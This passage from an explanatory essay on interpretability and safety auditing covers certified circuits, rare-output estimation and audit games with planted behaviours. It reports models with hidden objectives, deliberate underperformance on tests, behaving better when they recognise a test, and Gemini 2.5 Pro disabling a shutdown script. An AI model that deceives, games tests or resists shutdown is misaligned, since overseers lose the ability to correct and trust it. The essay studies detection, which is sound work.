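| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 46.5% | 100% | 0.23 | 2,971 |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19.2% | 100% | 0.31 | 612 |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 29.6 | 27.6% | 100% | 0.11 | 991 |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 6.8 | 9.5% | 100% | 0.01 | 180 |

The 100% figures follow from the method, which only accepts removals that it can certify. The more informative results are that most of the sampled circuits failed and that one to three extra components were enough to fix them. A certified CIFAR-10 circuit took about 50 minutes to produce instead of a quarter of a second, and certifying patching robustness took about 90 minutes. Between a third and two-thirds of the circuits made with zero or mean ablation passed the patching test, and the certified circuits were about the same size.

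This work is all on a small scale. The networks are standard image classifiers from a verification competition, and the regions contain only slightly altered versions of the reference images. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models.

Whether a verifier detects that a circuit omits a rare branch can depend on the size of the region it checks. If each input of an ordinary $8,000 payment can vary by up to 0.1, then *p* + *q* − 1 is at most −0.8, so *h₂* stays at zero and the verifier would certify the circuit through *h₁* even though it omits the hidden branch. If the region included every payment within the limit and all values of *p* and *q* from 0 to 1, the circuit would fail, and the verifier could return a payment with both marks as the counterexample, even if nobody had suspected the marks beforehand.

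For a language model, a small region would probably be even less informative. The model represents each token as a list of numbers, and slightly changing those numbers normally doesn't produce the list for another token, so the certificate might cover only one real prompt.

### Four meanings of "minimal"

A certified circuit should also be short, but researchers can mean several things by a minimal circuit. Hadad and colleagues show the differences with a toy network that has two inputs, *x₁* and *x₂*, and six components:

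- *v₁* = *x₂*
- *v₂* and *v₃* both equal *x₁*
- *v₄* and *v₅* both equal *x₁* XOR *x₂*
- *v₆* = *x₂* XOR *x₂*, which is always 0

The output combines all six with XOR, so it is 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The duplicates cancel, and the output always equals *x₂*. All of the following circuits give exactly the right answer:

| Kind of minimality | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | Removing some one component breaks the circuit | *v₁* to *v₅* |
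| Locally minimal | Removing any one component breaks it | *v₁*, *v₂*, *v₃* |
| Subset-minimal | Removing any group of components breaks it | *v₂*, *v₄* |
| Cardinally minimal | No faithful circuit has fewer components | *v₁* |

Removing either *v₂* or *v₃* from the locally minimal circuit gives wrong answers, so both look essential, but removing both together changes nothing. Even the subset-minimal circuit is twice as long as it needs to be. A search that tests single removals, as ACDC does, can't rule out either problem.

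The search gets stuck because adding a component to a faithful circuit can make it unfaithful. Here, *v₁* alone is faithful, adding *v₂* makes the circuit unfaithful, and adding *v₃* makes it faithful again. A test of faithfulness is monotonic if every circuit that contains a faithful circuit is also faithful. Hadad and colleagues prove that with a monotonic test, removing components one at a time always ends in a subset-minimal circuit. Monotonicity also lets a reader add detail to a correct description without making it wrong.

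A circuit that passes an ordinary test can fail it once an omitted component is put back. A test that requires both input and patching robustness prevents this under two conditions. The region for patching must include the region for inputs, and any values that components can take separately must count as possible together. If a circuit is right whatever values the omitted components take, it will still be right when one of them is put back, because the test already covered that component's real value.

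The second condition can make circuits longer. In the toy network, *v₂* and *v₃* are always equal, but the test would have to cover cases where one is 0 and the other is 1. Every component from *v₁* to *v₅* could then change the answer, so the shortest circuit that passes would have five components instead of one.

Monotonicity also lets researchers prove a lower limit on a circuit's size. If a circuit containing everything except a particular group of components is unfaithful, every faithful circuit must contain at least one member of that group. Hadad and colleagues looked for such groups of up to three components, then calculated the smallest set that includes a member of each group. No circuit that passes the test can be smaller than this set, and some of their circuits were exactly that size.

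### Estimating how often a rare output occurs

Even without a proof, an estimate of how often the network does something undesirable may be useful. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), studies how to estimate the probability that a model's top choice is a given target token when its inputs are drawn from a given distribution.

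Their targets had probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and each method could run the model about 65,000 times. That many random inputs would have a 48% chance of producing the most common target at least once and about a 1 in 15,000 chance of producing the rarest, so the sample-size formula for a percentile doesn't help with events this rare.

One solution is importance sampling, which makes the event more common in the sample and then gives each occurrence less weight to correct for this. For the payment network, suppose someone generates 1,000 payments and gives each mark an independent 50% chance of appearing. About 250 payments will have both marks. In reality one payment in a million has both, so each of the 250 counts as 0.000004 of a payment. Together they add up to 0.001 in 1,000 payments, which is the correct rate of one in a million.

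This works only if the search finds the inputs that matter. Wu and Hilton's methods use gradients to choose tokens that make the target more likely. On an ordinary payment, adding just one of the marks leaves *h₂* at zero, so the gradient doesn't show that either mark matters. Such a search could easily miss the combination of both marks and estimate the probability as zero.

The other approach looks at values inside the model and doesn't need a triggering input. Wu and Hilton's method, quadratic logit decomposition (QLD), splits each recorded activation into two parts, one that points towards the target and one that holds the rest. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 activations give more than 4 billion combinations. The estimate is the share of these combinations that produce the target.

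A simplified version shows why this can work for the payment network. A batch of 10,000 payments has about 10 with the word, about 10 with the three digits, and most likely none with both. Pairing the word status of each payment with the digit status of every payment gives 100 million combinations, of which about 100 have both the word and the digits, which is again one in a million. But this estimate is right only if the word and the digits occur independently. If the people who know about the branch always use both, the true rate will be much higher.

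In Wu and Hilton's tests on small language models, both approaches did better than plain sampling, and importance sampling did best. However, Wu and Hilton first adjusted every method's estimates with a formula fitted to known probabilities. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) object that an auditor wouldn't have those probabilities, which the methods are meant to find. Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison without the adjustment, on models with one, two and four layers, and used an error score that stays finite when an estimate is zero.

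Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens. QLD avoided this but tended to overestimate, and its error was greatest for those tokens. It removes simple correlations between the parts of an activation, but this doesn't make the parts independent.

Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that estimates the probability in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target, makes slightly altered copies of them, and repeats this until some produce the target. If one in ten activations passes each of nine stages, the estimated probability is one in a billion. The altered copies come from a distribution fitted to the model's real activations, so errors in that fit carry over into the estimate.

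The new method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but more scattered, and some were far too low. It did better than QLD on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, but QLD did better when underestimates counted more heavily. This is only a weak reason to prefer QLD for a safety check, because its estimates are conservative due to a false assumption, which could cause underestimates on another model.

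The reference figures are also uncertain, because they come from about 4.3 billion random inputs, in which a one-in-a-billion event would occur only about four times. And the target is always a single token, whereas harmful behaviour usually takes many tokens.

### Reading probabilities from the weights

ARC has since tried to make such estimates without running the network. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) start with statistics of the inputs, such as their means and how they vary together. They then calculate how each layer changes these statistics, until they reach the output. More accurate versions also track how far the values depart from a bell curve.

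The tests used MLPs with random weights, four hidden layers and 256 neurons per layer. In one experiment, the event was an internal value rising above 3. Using about as much compute as 5,695 ordinary runs, the method estimated probabilities near one in 570,000 with a typical error of less than 30%. Sampling with the same budget does worse than guessing zero for any event rarer than one in 5,695. The method kept its advantage until events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than that.

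These results are encouraging for a method that works from the weights, but they aren't bounds. The error is averaged over many random networks, so it could be much larger for a particular one. Accuracy also falls with depth, and with eight hidden layers, the most detailed version of the method did worse than sampling.

Random weights are also easier to handle than those of a trained network, where specific combinations of values can matter far more than their averages suggest. The payment network is an extreme example. The sum *p* + *q* has a mean of 0.002 and a standard deviation of about 0.045. If it followed a bell curve with those figures, it would exceed 1 less than once in 10¹⁰⁰ payments. It actually exceeds 1 whenever a payment has both marks, which happens once in a million payments. Tracking more than the mean and variance would help, but the method would need a way to determine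 what else to track.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes to solve this with "advice", its term in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* for extra information that identifies the important combinations. A second program would update the advice after every training step. The proposal builds on a conjecture that Eric Neyman (2025), in *ARC progress update*, calls the matching sampling principle, which is that a method that works from a network's structure can always estimate at least as well as random sampling. Wu, Lecomte and colleagues add that the method would need information about how training produced the weights. Nobody has shown that this is possible for a trained language model.

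The advice wouldn't be a description people could read. According to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, a network with a trillion parameters might need an explanation with about a trillion parameters, which is close to Ryan's estimate for the "model manual". A very specific question could require additional advice roughly as long as the question. This may not matter for ARC's purposes, because a program would read the explanation and people would see only the answer.

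The eventual aim is to use the estimates in training. The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate is acceptably small. Ordinary training might never encounter a catastrophe, so it would not teach the model to avoid one. So far, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues have used their estimates to train an MLP with eight neurons per layer to imitate one with sixteen, and this was slightly less efficient than ordinary training.

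### Guarantees, inputs and costs

| Method | What it establishes | Inputs covered | Cost in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proof | The model is right on at least a stated share of inputs | All 16.8 million, counted equally | 34 million operations for 95%, 2 million for 70% |
| Modular addition proof | The MLP's error is below a stated limit | All 3,481 pairs | Proportional to the number of weights |
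| Certified circuit | Circuit and network agree within a tolerance on every input | Small regions around chosen images | 3 to 50 minutes per circuit for input robustness |
| Importance sampling and QLD | An estimate of a token's probability, with no guarantee | A stated distribution of text | About 65,000 runs |
| Calculation from the weights | An estimate that is accurate on average for random MLPs | Random inputs that follow a bell curve | About as much as 5,695 runs |

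Only the first three can rule anything out, and researchers have applied them successfully only to networks far smaller than a commercial language model. The estimates scale better, but a low estimate might mean that the event is rare or that the method missed how it happens.

All five depend on someone stating what to check. This is easier than guessing a trigger, because an auditor at the bank who didn't know about the word or the digits could still ask how often the network allows a payment of more than $50,000. Stating what to check is much harder for a language model, where the undesirable outcome might be a lie or subtly flawed code, because a program would need an exact definition of either before it could prove or estimate anything.

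## What a description can and cannot settle in a safety check

In a safety check, auditors often need to know whether any input makes the model do something unacceptable. If *X* is the set of inputs the model could receive and *U* is the set of unacceptable outputs, they are looking for an *x* in *X* whose output *f_w(x)* is in *U*. Finding one settles the question, but ruling them out requires testing every input in *X* or proving something about all of them. Such proofs have so far worked only for small networks, so auditors of larger models have to work with descriptions that leave things out.

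### How much it means to find nothing

An auditor at the bank might ask whether the payment network ever allows a payment of more than $50,000. Suppose the description shows that two marks on a payment together lower its score by 100. The auditor can create a $90,000 test payment with both marks and run it through the original network. If the network allows it, the answer is yes, even if the rest of the description is incomplete.

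If a description shows no harmful branch, either the network has none or the description has left it out. Suppose that 5% of networks like this one have a harmful branch, and that descriptions include it 60% of the time. Of 1,000 networks, 50 have a harmful branch. The descriptions show 30 of these and miss 20, so 20 of the 970 networks that look clean have a harmful branch. Finding nothing therefore lowers the probability of a harmful branch from 5% to about 2.1%. If descriptions include the branch only 10% of the time, 45 of the 995 networks that look clean have one, and the probability falls only to about 4.5%.

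In general, if π is the probability before the check and *r* is the chance that the description keeps a harmful branch, the probability after finding nothing is

π(1 − *r*) / (π(1 − *r*) + 1 − π).

Getting from 5% to below 0.1% would take an *r* of more than 98%. That *r* has to be for the kind of branch the auditor is worried about, because a circuit that recovers 99% of a network's average performance could still leave out nearly every branch that acts on one input in a million.

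The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every harmful branch the description keeps. If the description keeps the branch 60% of the time but the auditor recognises it only half the time, *r* is really 30%, and the probability of harm after finding nothing is about 3.6%. Auditors can also raise false alarms. If one in ten harmless networks has a description that seems to contain a harmful branch, the auditor would flag 95 harmless networks and 30 harmful ones, so a flagged network would have only a 24% chance of being harmful. A positive result gets most of its strength from running the suspicious input through the original network.

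A second check helps if it catches harmful branches that the first one misses. Suppose it also catches 60% of harmful branches, whether or not the first one caught them. It would find 12 of the 20 that the first check missed, leaving 8 among 958 clean-looking networks, or about 0.8%. If both checks miss the same branches, the share stays at 2.1%. Some planted behaviours may be computationally infeasible to detect, even for someone who has all the weights.

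### Understanding a part and searching the whole model

The safety researcher Evan Hubinger (2022), in *A transparency and interpretability tech tree*, distinguishes best-case from worst-case transparency. Best-case transparency means choosing a piece of a model and understanding it well, as when someone asks what a particular attention head does. Worst-case transparency means answering questions about the entire model, such as "does X exist in the model anywhere?" In the payment network, knowing that *h₁* detects large payments is best-case transparency. Knowing that nothing except *h₂* can lower the score is worst-case transparency. (Worst-case faithfulness is a separate idea, since it covers every input, not every part of the model.)

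Nearly all published circuits give best-case transparency. Hubinger thinks this is a necessary first step, because people who have never properly understood one part of a model will easily fool themselves about the whole. But he warns that it doesn't guarantee finding deception, which could be in the parts nobody has understood or arise from how well-understood parts interact.

Hubinger calls a model deceptive if it behaves well in training because it has some understanding of the training process and how to manipulate it. Such a model could follow a simple policy of behaving well until something very unusual happens. Auditors would struggle to produce an input that reveals the problem, so they would have to find it in the model's internals. He expects this to be the hardest task for transparency tools. The possibility of deception also makes tools that work only on non-deceptive models less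 useful, because auditors would first need to know whether a model is deceptive.

Hubinger suggests checking instead for a precursor that the bad behaviour requires. For example, developers might check that a model plans only a short way ahead, which could be easier than looking for deception directly. This works only if the precursor is really necessary. Hubinger notes that a model with a short planning horizon might still cooperate with later versions of itself and behave as if it had a long one.

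The payment network can allow a payment over $5,000 only if some component lowers the score, so such a component is a precursor an auditor can look for. An auditor who lists them all will find *h₂*, and an empty list would prove that the network never allows a payment over $5,000. Nobody has found such a simple precursor for deception in a language model.

Developers can also spoil a check by training on its results. Suppose the bank penalised any weight below −50 during training. The network could end up with two copies of *h₂*, each with a weight of −50, and every score would stay the same. Hubinger calls a tool "robust to training" if its answers stay correct when developers train on them, and in 2022 he judged that there had been essentially no progress towards such tools.

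### Audits of models with planted behaviours

Researchers can estimate *r* by planting a behaviour in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes two such games from 2025. In one, by Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, three of four teams discovered that a model had a hidden objective of exploiting flaws in its training rewards. In the other, by Taylor and colleagues, auditors with access only to the models' inputs and outputs could not identify the ones that deliberately did badly on tests. Games with human teams are hard to repeat, because auditors are scarce and can't replay a game once they know the answer.

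Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models and replaced the human auditors with an AI agent. They started from Llama 3.3 70B and chose 14 behaviours, such as flattering the user, inventing citations about AI safety, and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. For each behaviour, they trained some models on 6,000 conversations, half of which showed the behaviour, and others on 40,000 invented documents that described it. They then trained each model not to confess, using either a milder method or a tougher one that also penalised confessions directly.

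The agent, a Claude Haiku 4.5 model, could always chat with the target. In most of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. It investigated each target 16 times with each set-up and made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right. These are some of the overall success rates:

| Tool | Reads or changes internal values? | Success |
|---|---|---:|
| Continuing plain text, with helper | No | 58.0% |
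| Writing the user's next message, with helper | No | 53.2% |
| Fixing the start of the answer, with helper | No | 51.6% |
| Chat only | No | 35.5% |
| Summaries from an automated tester | No | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | Yes | 22.3% |

The "helper" is another language model that writes many varied prompts, runs them on the target and returns all the results. Without it, the first three tools did no better than chat. Steering means adding a direction to the model's internal values to change its behaviour. Here it made models output confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

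Five tools, including sparse autoencoders and activation oracles, used internal values. On the easiest models, which had learned from documents and had the milder training against confession, these five averaged a 46.9% success rate, compared with 40.2% for chat alone. On models that had learned from conversations and had the same milder training, they made almost no difference. With the tougher training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. No tool helped much on the hardest group, where the average success rate was 22.2%.

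Internal evidence helped a lot in some cases. One behaviour, scepticism about AI regulation, appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. On one model, the agent found it in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government. With activation oracles, the agent found it in 14 runs. But two of the tools with a helper reached 15 without looking inside the model.

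Another planted behaviour is more like a rare branch, since the model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic and behaved normally with everyone else. Chat alone rarely revealed this, and none of the internal tools helped. Three of those tools read the model's activations on 50 generic prompts, which probably didn't activate the branch. The agent succeeded in 14 or 15 of 16 runs when it had the model write the user's messages. Many of these imagined users claimed to be from Anthropic, which revealed the condition. This is encouraging because nobody had to guess the trigger, but the method depended on the model having learned to produce text like its training data.

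An auditor can also fail to use what a tool reveals. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving them. The sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the auditing agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. In a real audit, missing this evidence would lower *r*, just as pruning the features would.

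If a search had a 58% chance of catching a behaviour in a real model, finding nothing would lower a 5% prior to 2.2%. If the chance were 22.2%, as in the hardest group, finding nothing would lower the prior only to 3.9%. These figures may be too favourable. All 56 models had a planted behaviour and the agent had ten guesses, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would accuse a harmless model. Sheshadri and colleagues add that this kind of narrow training leaves traces that may make the models easier to audit than ones whose faults develop more diffusely. The tools didn't include a pruned circuit or any other account of the whole network, so the results provide little evidence about how well those would do.

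### Internal evidence before a release

*A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, describes Anthropic's 2025 audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which used evidence from inside the model shortly before its release. On Anthropic's existing tests, the rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests, and it chose the most ethical action when it recognised one. When a team led by Jack Lindsey subtracted a direction associated with being tested from the model's internal numerical values, the rate rose to about 8%.

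This result was valuable because it showed that the zero couldn't be taken at face value. The team got the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts, without a circuit or a full account of how the model recognised tests. Directions from sparse autoencoders did no better.

The 8% is harder to interpret. Subtracting the direction only partly removed the model's awareness of being tested, so the true rate could be higher. The subtraction could also have caused some of the bad behaviour as a side effect, a difficulty the DeepMind team raises for work of this kind. The audit found a problem that the tests had hidden, but it couldn't rule out others, because the tests still covered only the situations someone had thought to include.

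Auditors can sometimes explain a model's behaviour without looking inside it. The DeepMind team investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of maths problems. They read the model's chain of thought, the working it writes out before an answer, and saw that it treated the instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown as conflicting. When they changed the prompt to say that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. This was a good explanation of behaviour they had already seen, but auditors searching for behaviour that nobody has seen may find no hint of it in the chain of thought on ordinary prompts.

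### Whether looking inside can make models reliably safe

Developers currently discover jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) only by trying them. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that if developers could look inside a model, they might eventually be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and find out what dangerous knowledge the model has. Both aims require worst-case transparency.

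Nanda (2025) used to accept the argument that only interpretability can provide reliable safeguards, because a deceptive AI could easily fake its outputs but not its internal workings. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, he agrees that outputs can mislead, but replies that interpretability has equally serious problems, including superposition and the errors in its best tools. He thinks it would be incredibly hard to prove that a model contains no circuit for deception. Auditors couldn't be sure that they hadn't missed it, and nobody knows whether they would need to understand 90% of the model or 99.99%.

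Such percentages are hard to use unless someone says what they measure. In a model with 100 billion weights, understanding 99.9% of the weights leaves 100 million unexplained, easily enough to contain a harmful branch. Explaining 99.9% of the model's ordinary outputs may leave even more weights unexplained.

A commenter suggested that developers with a 99.9% account could run the account instead of the network, leaving out the 0.1% that might contain deception. Filan had made a similar proposal, to deploy the network rebuilt from its description. This would work for the payment network. A bank that ran "block payments over $5,000" as its program would remove the hidden branch without discovering it.

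For language models, the description would have to be far better than any that exists. Another commenter said that no explanation he knew of accounted for more than about 20 to 50% of the tiny part of a model it was meant to explain. Nanda also doubted that running the description would be enough, because a feature's exact strength can carry information that its label doesn't mention, and many pieces that make sense separately might combine in unexpected ways. He thought the idea could help if developers could fix these problems.

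Nanda doesn't expect current lines of research to provide highly reliable safeguards for superintelligent systems. By "highly reliable" he loosely means a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. He allows that large numbers of AI researchers might change this. Until then, he wants interpretability to be one of several layers of defence. The calculation with two checks supports this approach, provided the layers make different mistakes.

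Reading a model's chain of thought could be another layer of the safety check, and Nanda considers it an easier place to start. OpenAI agrees that the chain of thought currently seems informative about deception, but says that relying on it completely is a brittle strategy. One of Nanda's commenters expected that the most worrying models might reason in a form that people can't read.

Another commenter suggested that experiments might understate the advantage, on commercial models, of internal evidence over tools that use only inputs and outputs. Companies train their products heavily to sound friendly and harmless, while researchers put much less effort into the outputs of models with planted behaviours. *AuditBench* provides evidence against this, since its tougher training against confession hurt the internal tools too, but that training was still light compared with what a commercial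 model receives.

### Full understanding or useful tools

Leo Gao (2025), in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, argues that researchers should still try to understand networks completely. He compares testing a network's behaviour to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time. Each printout gives a little information, and the programmer may build up a false picture. He likens understanding the network to using a debugger, which shows what the program is doing and quickly exposes wrong assumptions. Gao also expects understanding to be more useful on future models, because developers who know why a safeguard works have a better idea of when it will stop working.

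Gao accepts that nobody has a precise definition of full understanding but thinks researchers can measure progress towards it. For instance, they can replace a feature's real activity with the activity that its written explanation predicts, and check whether the model still performs well. Every existing method scores zero on the strictest of these tests, so researchers use weaker ones. Gao sees this as room for improvement. An auditor today therefore has no description of a language model that has passed the tests a clean result would need.

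A commenter questioned whether the goal is possible even in principle, since no person could hold all the detail of a large model in their head. A weaker goal might be for a person to be able to answer any specific question, given plenty of time. Being certain of even one answer would still require all the detail, because the person would have to show that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model makes it wrong. Backup components and heads that work against the right answer make even approximate arguments difficult. The objection is strongest for questions about whether something exists anywhere in the model. Someone debugging a known fault needs much less detail, and Gao's analogy fits that case better.

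Google DeepMind's team gave up full understanding as its main goal. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team says that progress had been disappointing and that most existing methods struggle with large models that use tools and reason at length. The team now chooses a concrete task connected to safety, tries the simplest methods first, and judges a method by whether it helps with the task.

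One team's experience with sparse autoencoders challenges anyone who measures descriptions by brevity and faithfulness. The team spent much of 2024 on these tools and judged them by how accurately they reproduced a model's internal values with a given number of active features. The scores improved, but the team couldn't say what a smaller error allowed anyone to do. They learned more from testing predictions that could fail. For example, they expected classifiers built from a few readable features to cope better with unfamiliar data, but this was mostly false. The tools were useful for discovering things nobody was looking for, including a planted goal.

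Task scores can be misleading too. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a benchmark full of admissions but miss strategic deception. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that supports the new approach, identifies this as the approach's main risk, because the more researchers optimise for a task, the further it may drift from the real goal. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* is more critical and argues that work judged by such scores will crowd out work that produces understanding.

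Rare branches make this problem worse. If a benchmark mostly tests behaviours that appear on every tenth prompt, a tool that finds only those will score well, just as a pruned circuit does well on its average prompt. A better benchmark for this purpose would include many behaviours with unusual triggers and some models with nothing planted in them, and report results for each separately.

The DeepMind team thinks some researchers should continue with ambitious work, but that one more researcher would usually do more good on practical tasks. That is a reasonable way to divide people's time, but it doesn't answer the auditor's question, because although simple tools may find more problems, only something close to a full account could show that there are none.

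Hendrycks and Hiscott argue in AI Frontiers that the field should put fewer resources into mechanistic interpretability, though they don't ask researchers to stop exploring it. Besides the argument from length, they cite several disappointing results. Saliency maps, which supposedly highlight the parts of an image that a model relies on, barely changed when researchers replaced some of the model's layers with random values. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. A circuit in DeepMind's Chinchilla took months to find and worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

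They prefer to start from patterns of activity across many neurons, much as meteorologists study weather systems instead of molecules. Researchers can use these patterns to detect or change broad traits such as honesty. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 supports their case because the direction it used is a tool of this kind.

But their best objection to circuits, that compression loses the edge cases, also applies to their alternative, because a single direction for honesty is an even shorter description than a circuit. They point out that models largely keep their overall behaviour even when researchers remove entire layers, which suggests that broad patterns matter more than individual parts. Rare behaviour may not survive in the same way, though, and it may be what matters for a safety check.

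### Making short descriptions safer to use

An auditor limited to a short description can ask for one that suits the question being investigated. If the auditor wants to know what lets large payments through, the description should keep everything that can lower the score, however rarely it acts, and can drop components that only raise it. Someone investigating complaints about blocked payments would want the opposite. The two descriptions could have the same number of nodes and still be poor substitutes for each other.

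Severity weights can then make serious errors count more, but they have no effect on a branch that never appears in the data. One remedy is to assume that an unseen branch acts at the highest rate the data plausibly allow. If a component stays inactive on 10,000 random inputs, it could still act on up to about 3 in 10,000, with 95% confidence. The earlier branch has 10 edges, each with a penalty of 0.001, and removing it adds 8 nats of error on inputs where it acts. At a rate of 0.0003, removing the branch adds 0.0024 to the average error, which is less than the 0.01 penalty for keeping it. A severity weight of 5 raises the 0.0024 to 0.012, so the branch is kept.

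Researchers would have to estimate the 8 nats from the weights, since no input in the data shows the effect. They would also have to apply the same rule to every inactive component. A large dictionary can contain millions of these, so the description could become much longer. The rule works best with a specific question that excludes most inactive components.

The program should keep the full graph, including whatever it leaves out of the summary. An auditor could then expand any part of the description, or prune the graph again for a new question, without starting from the weights. This is close to Filan's expandable pseudocode. Storage costs little compared with training, so there is little reason to delete the detail after extracting it.

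The summary should also report its remainder. For the payment network, it could read:

> The network blocks payments over $5,000. This description omits three of its five edges. The omitted edges did not change the verdict on any of 10,000 test payments, but they could lower the score by up to 100, which is enough to allow any payment within the limit.

The last two sentences are short, but they would stop a careful auditor from approving the network. For a larger model, the report should include the source of the test inputs, the replacement values, the largest error found and any error terms. Usually nobody will be able to calculate the largest possible effect of the omitted parts, and the summary should include this limitation.

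Finally, the bank can keep checking after it starts using the network. It can run the short rule alongside the network and hold any payment on which their outputs differ until a person reviews it. Suppose the bank handles ten million payments a day and half are over $5,000. About ten will carry both marks, and the outputs will differ on about five of those. Staff can easily check five payments a day, and they would discover the hidden branch without having to guess the trigger.

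This depends on the description being very accurate. If it disagreed with the network on 1% of payments, staff would have 100,000 to check every day, and the five that mattered would be hard to find. The early decision trees disagreed with their networks 10 to 15% of the time, which would make the flags useless. Researchers could instead flag inputs that strongly activate the components the description omits, as Sharkey suggested for the part of a model involved in deception. They would still need a threshold that doesn't flag everything.

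Flagging also cannot begin until the input arrives. A bank can hold a payment for an hour, but a company whose model answers millions of people within seconds would find it much harder to wait.
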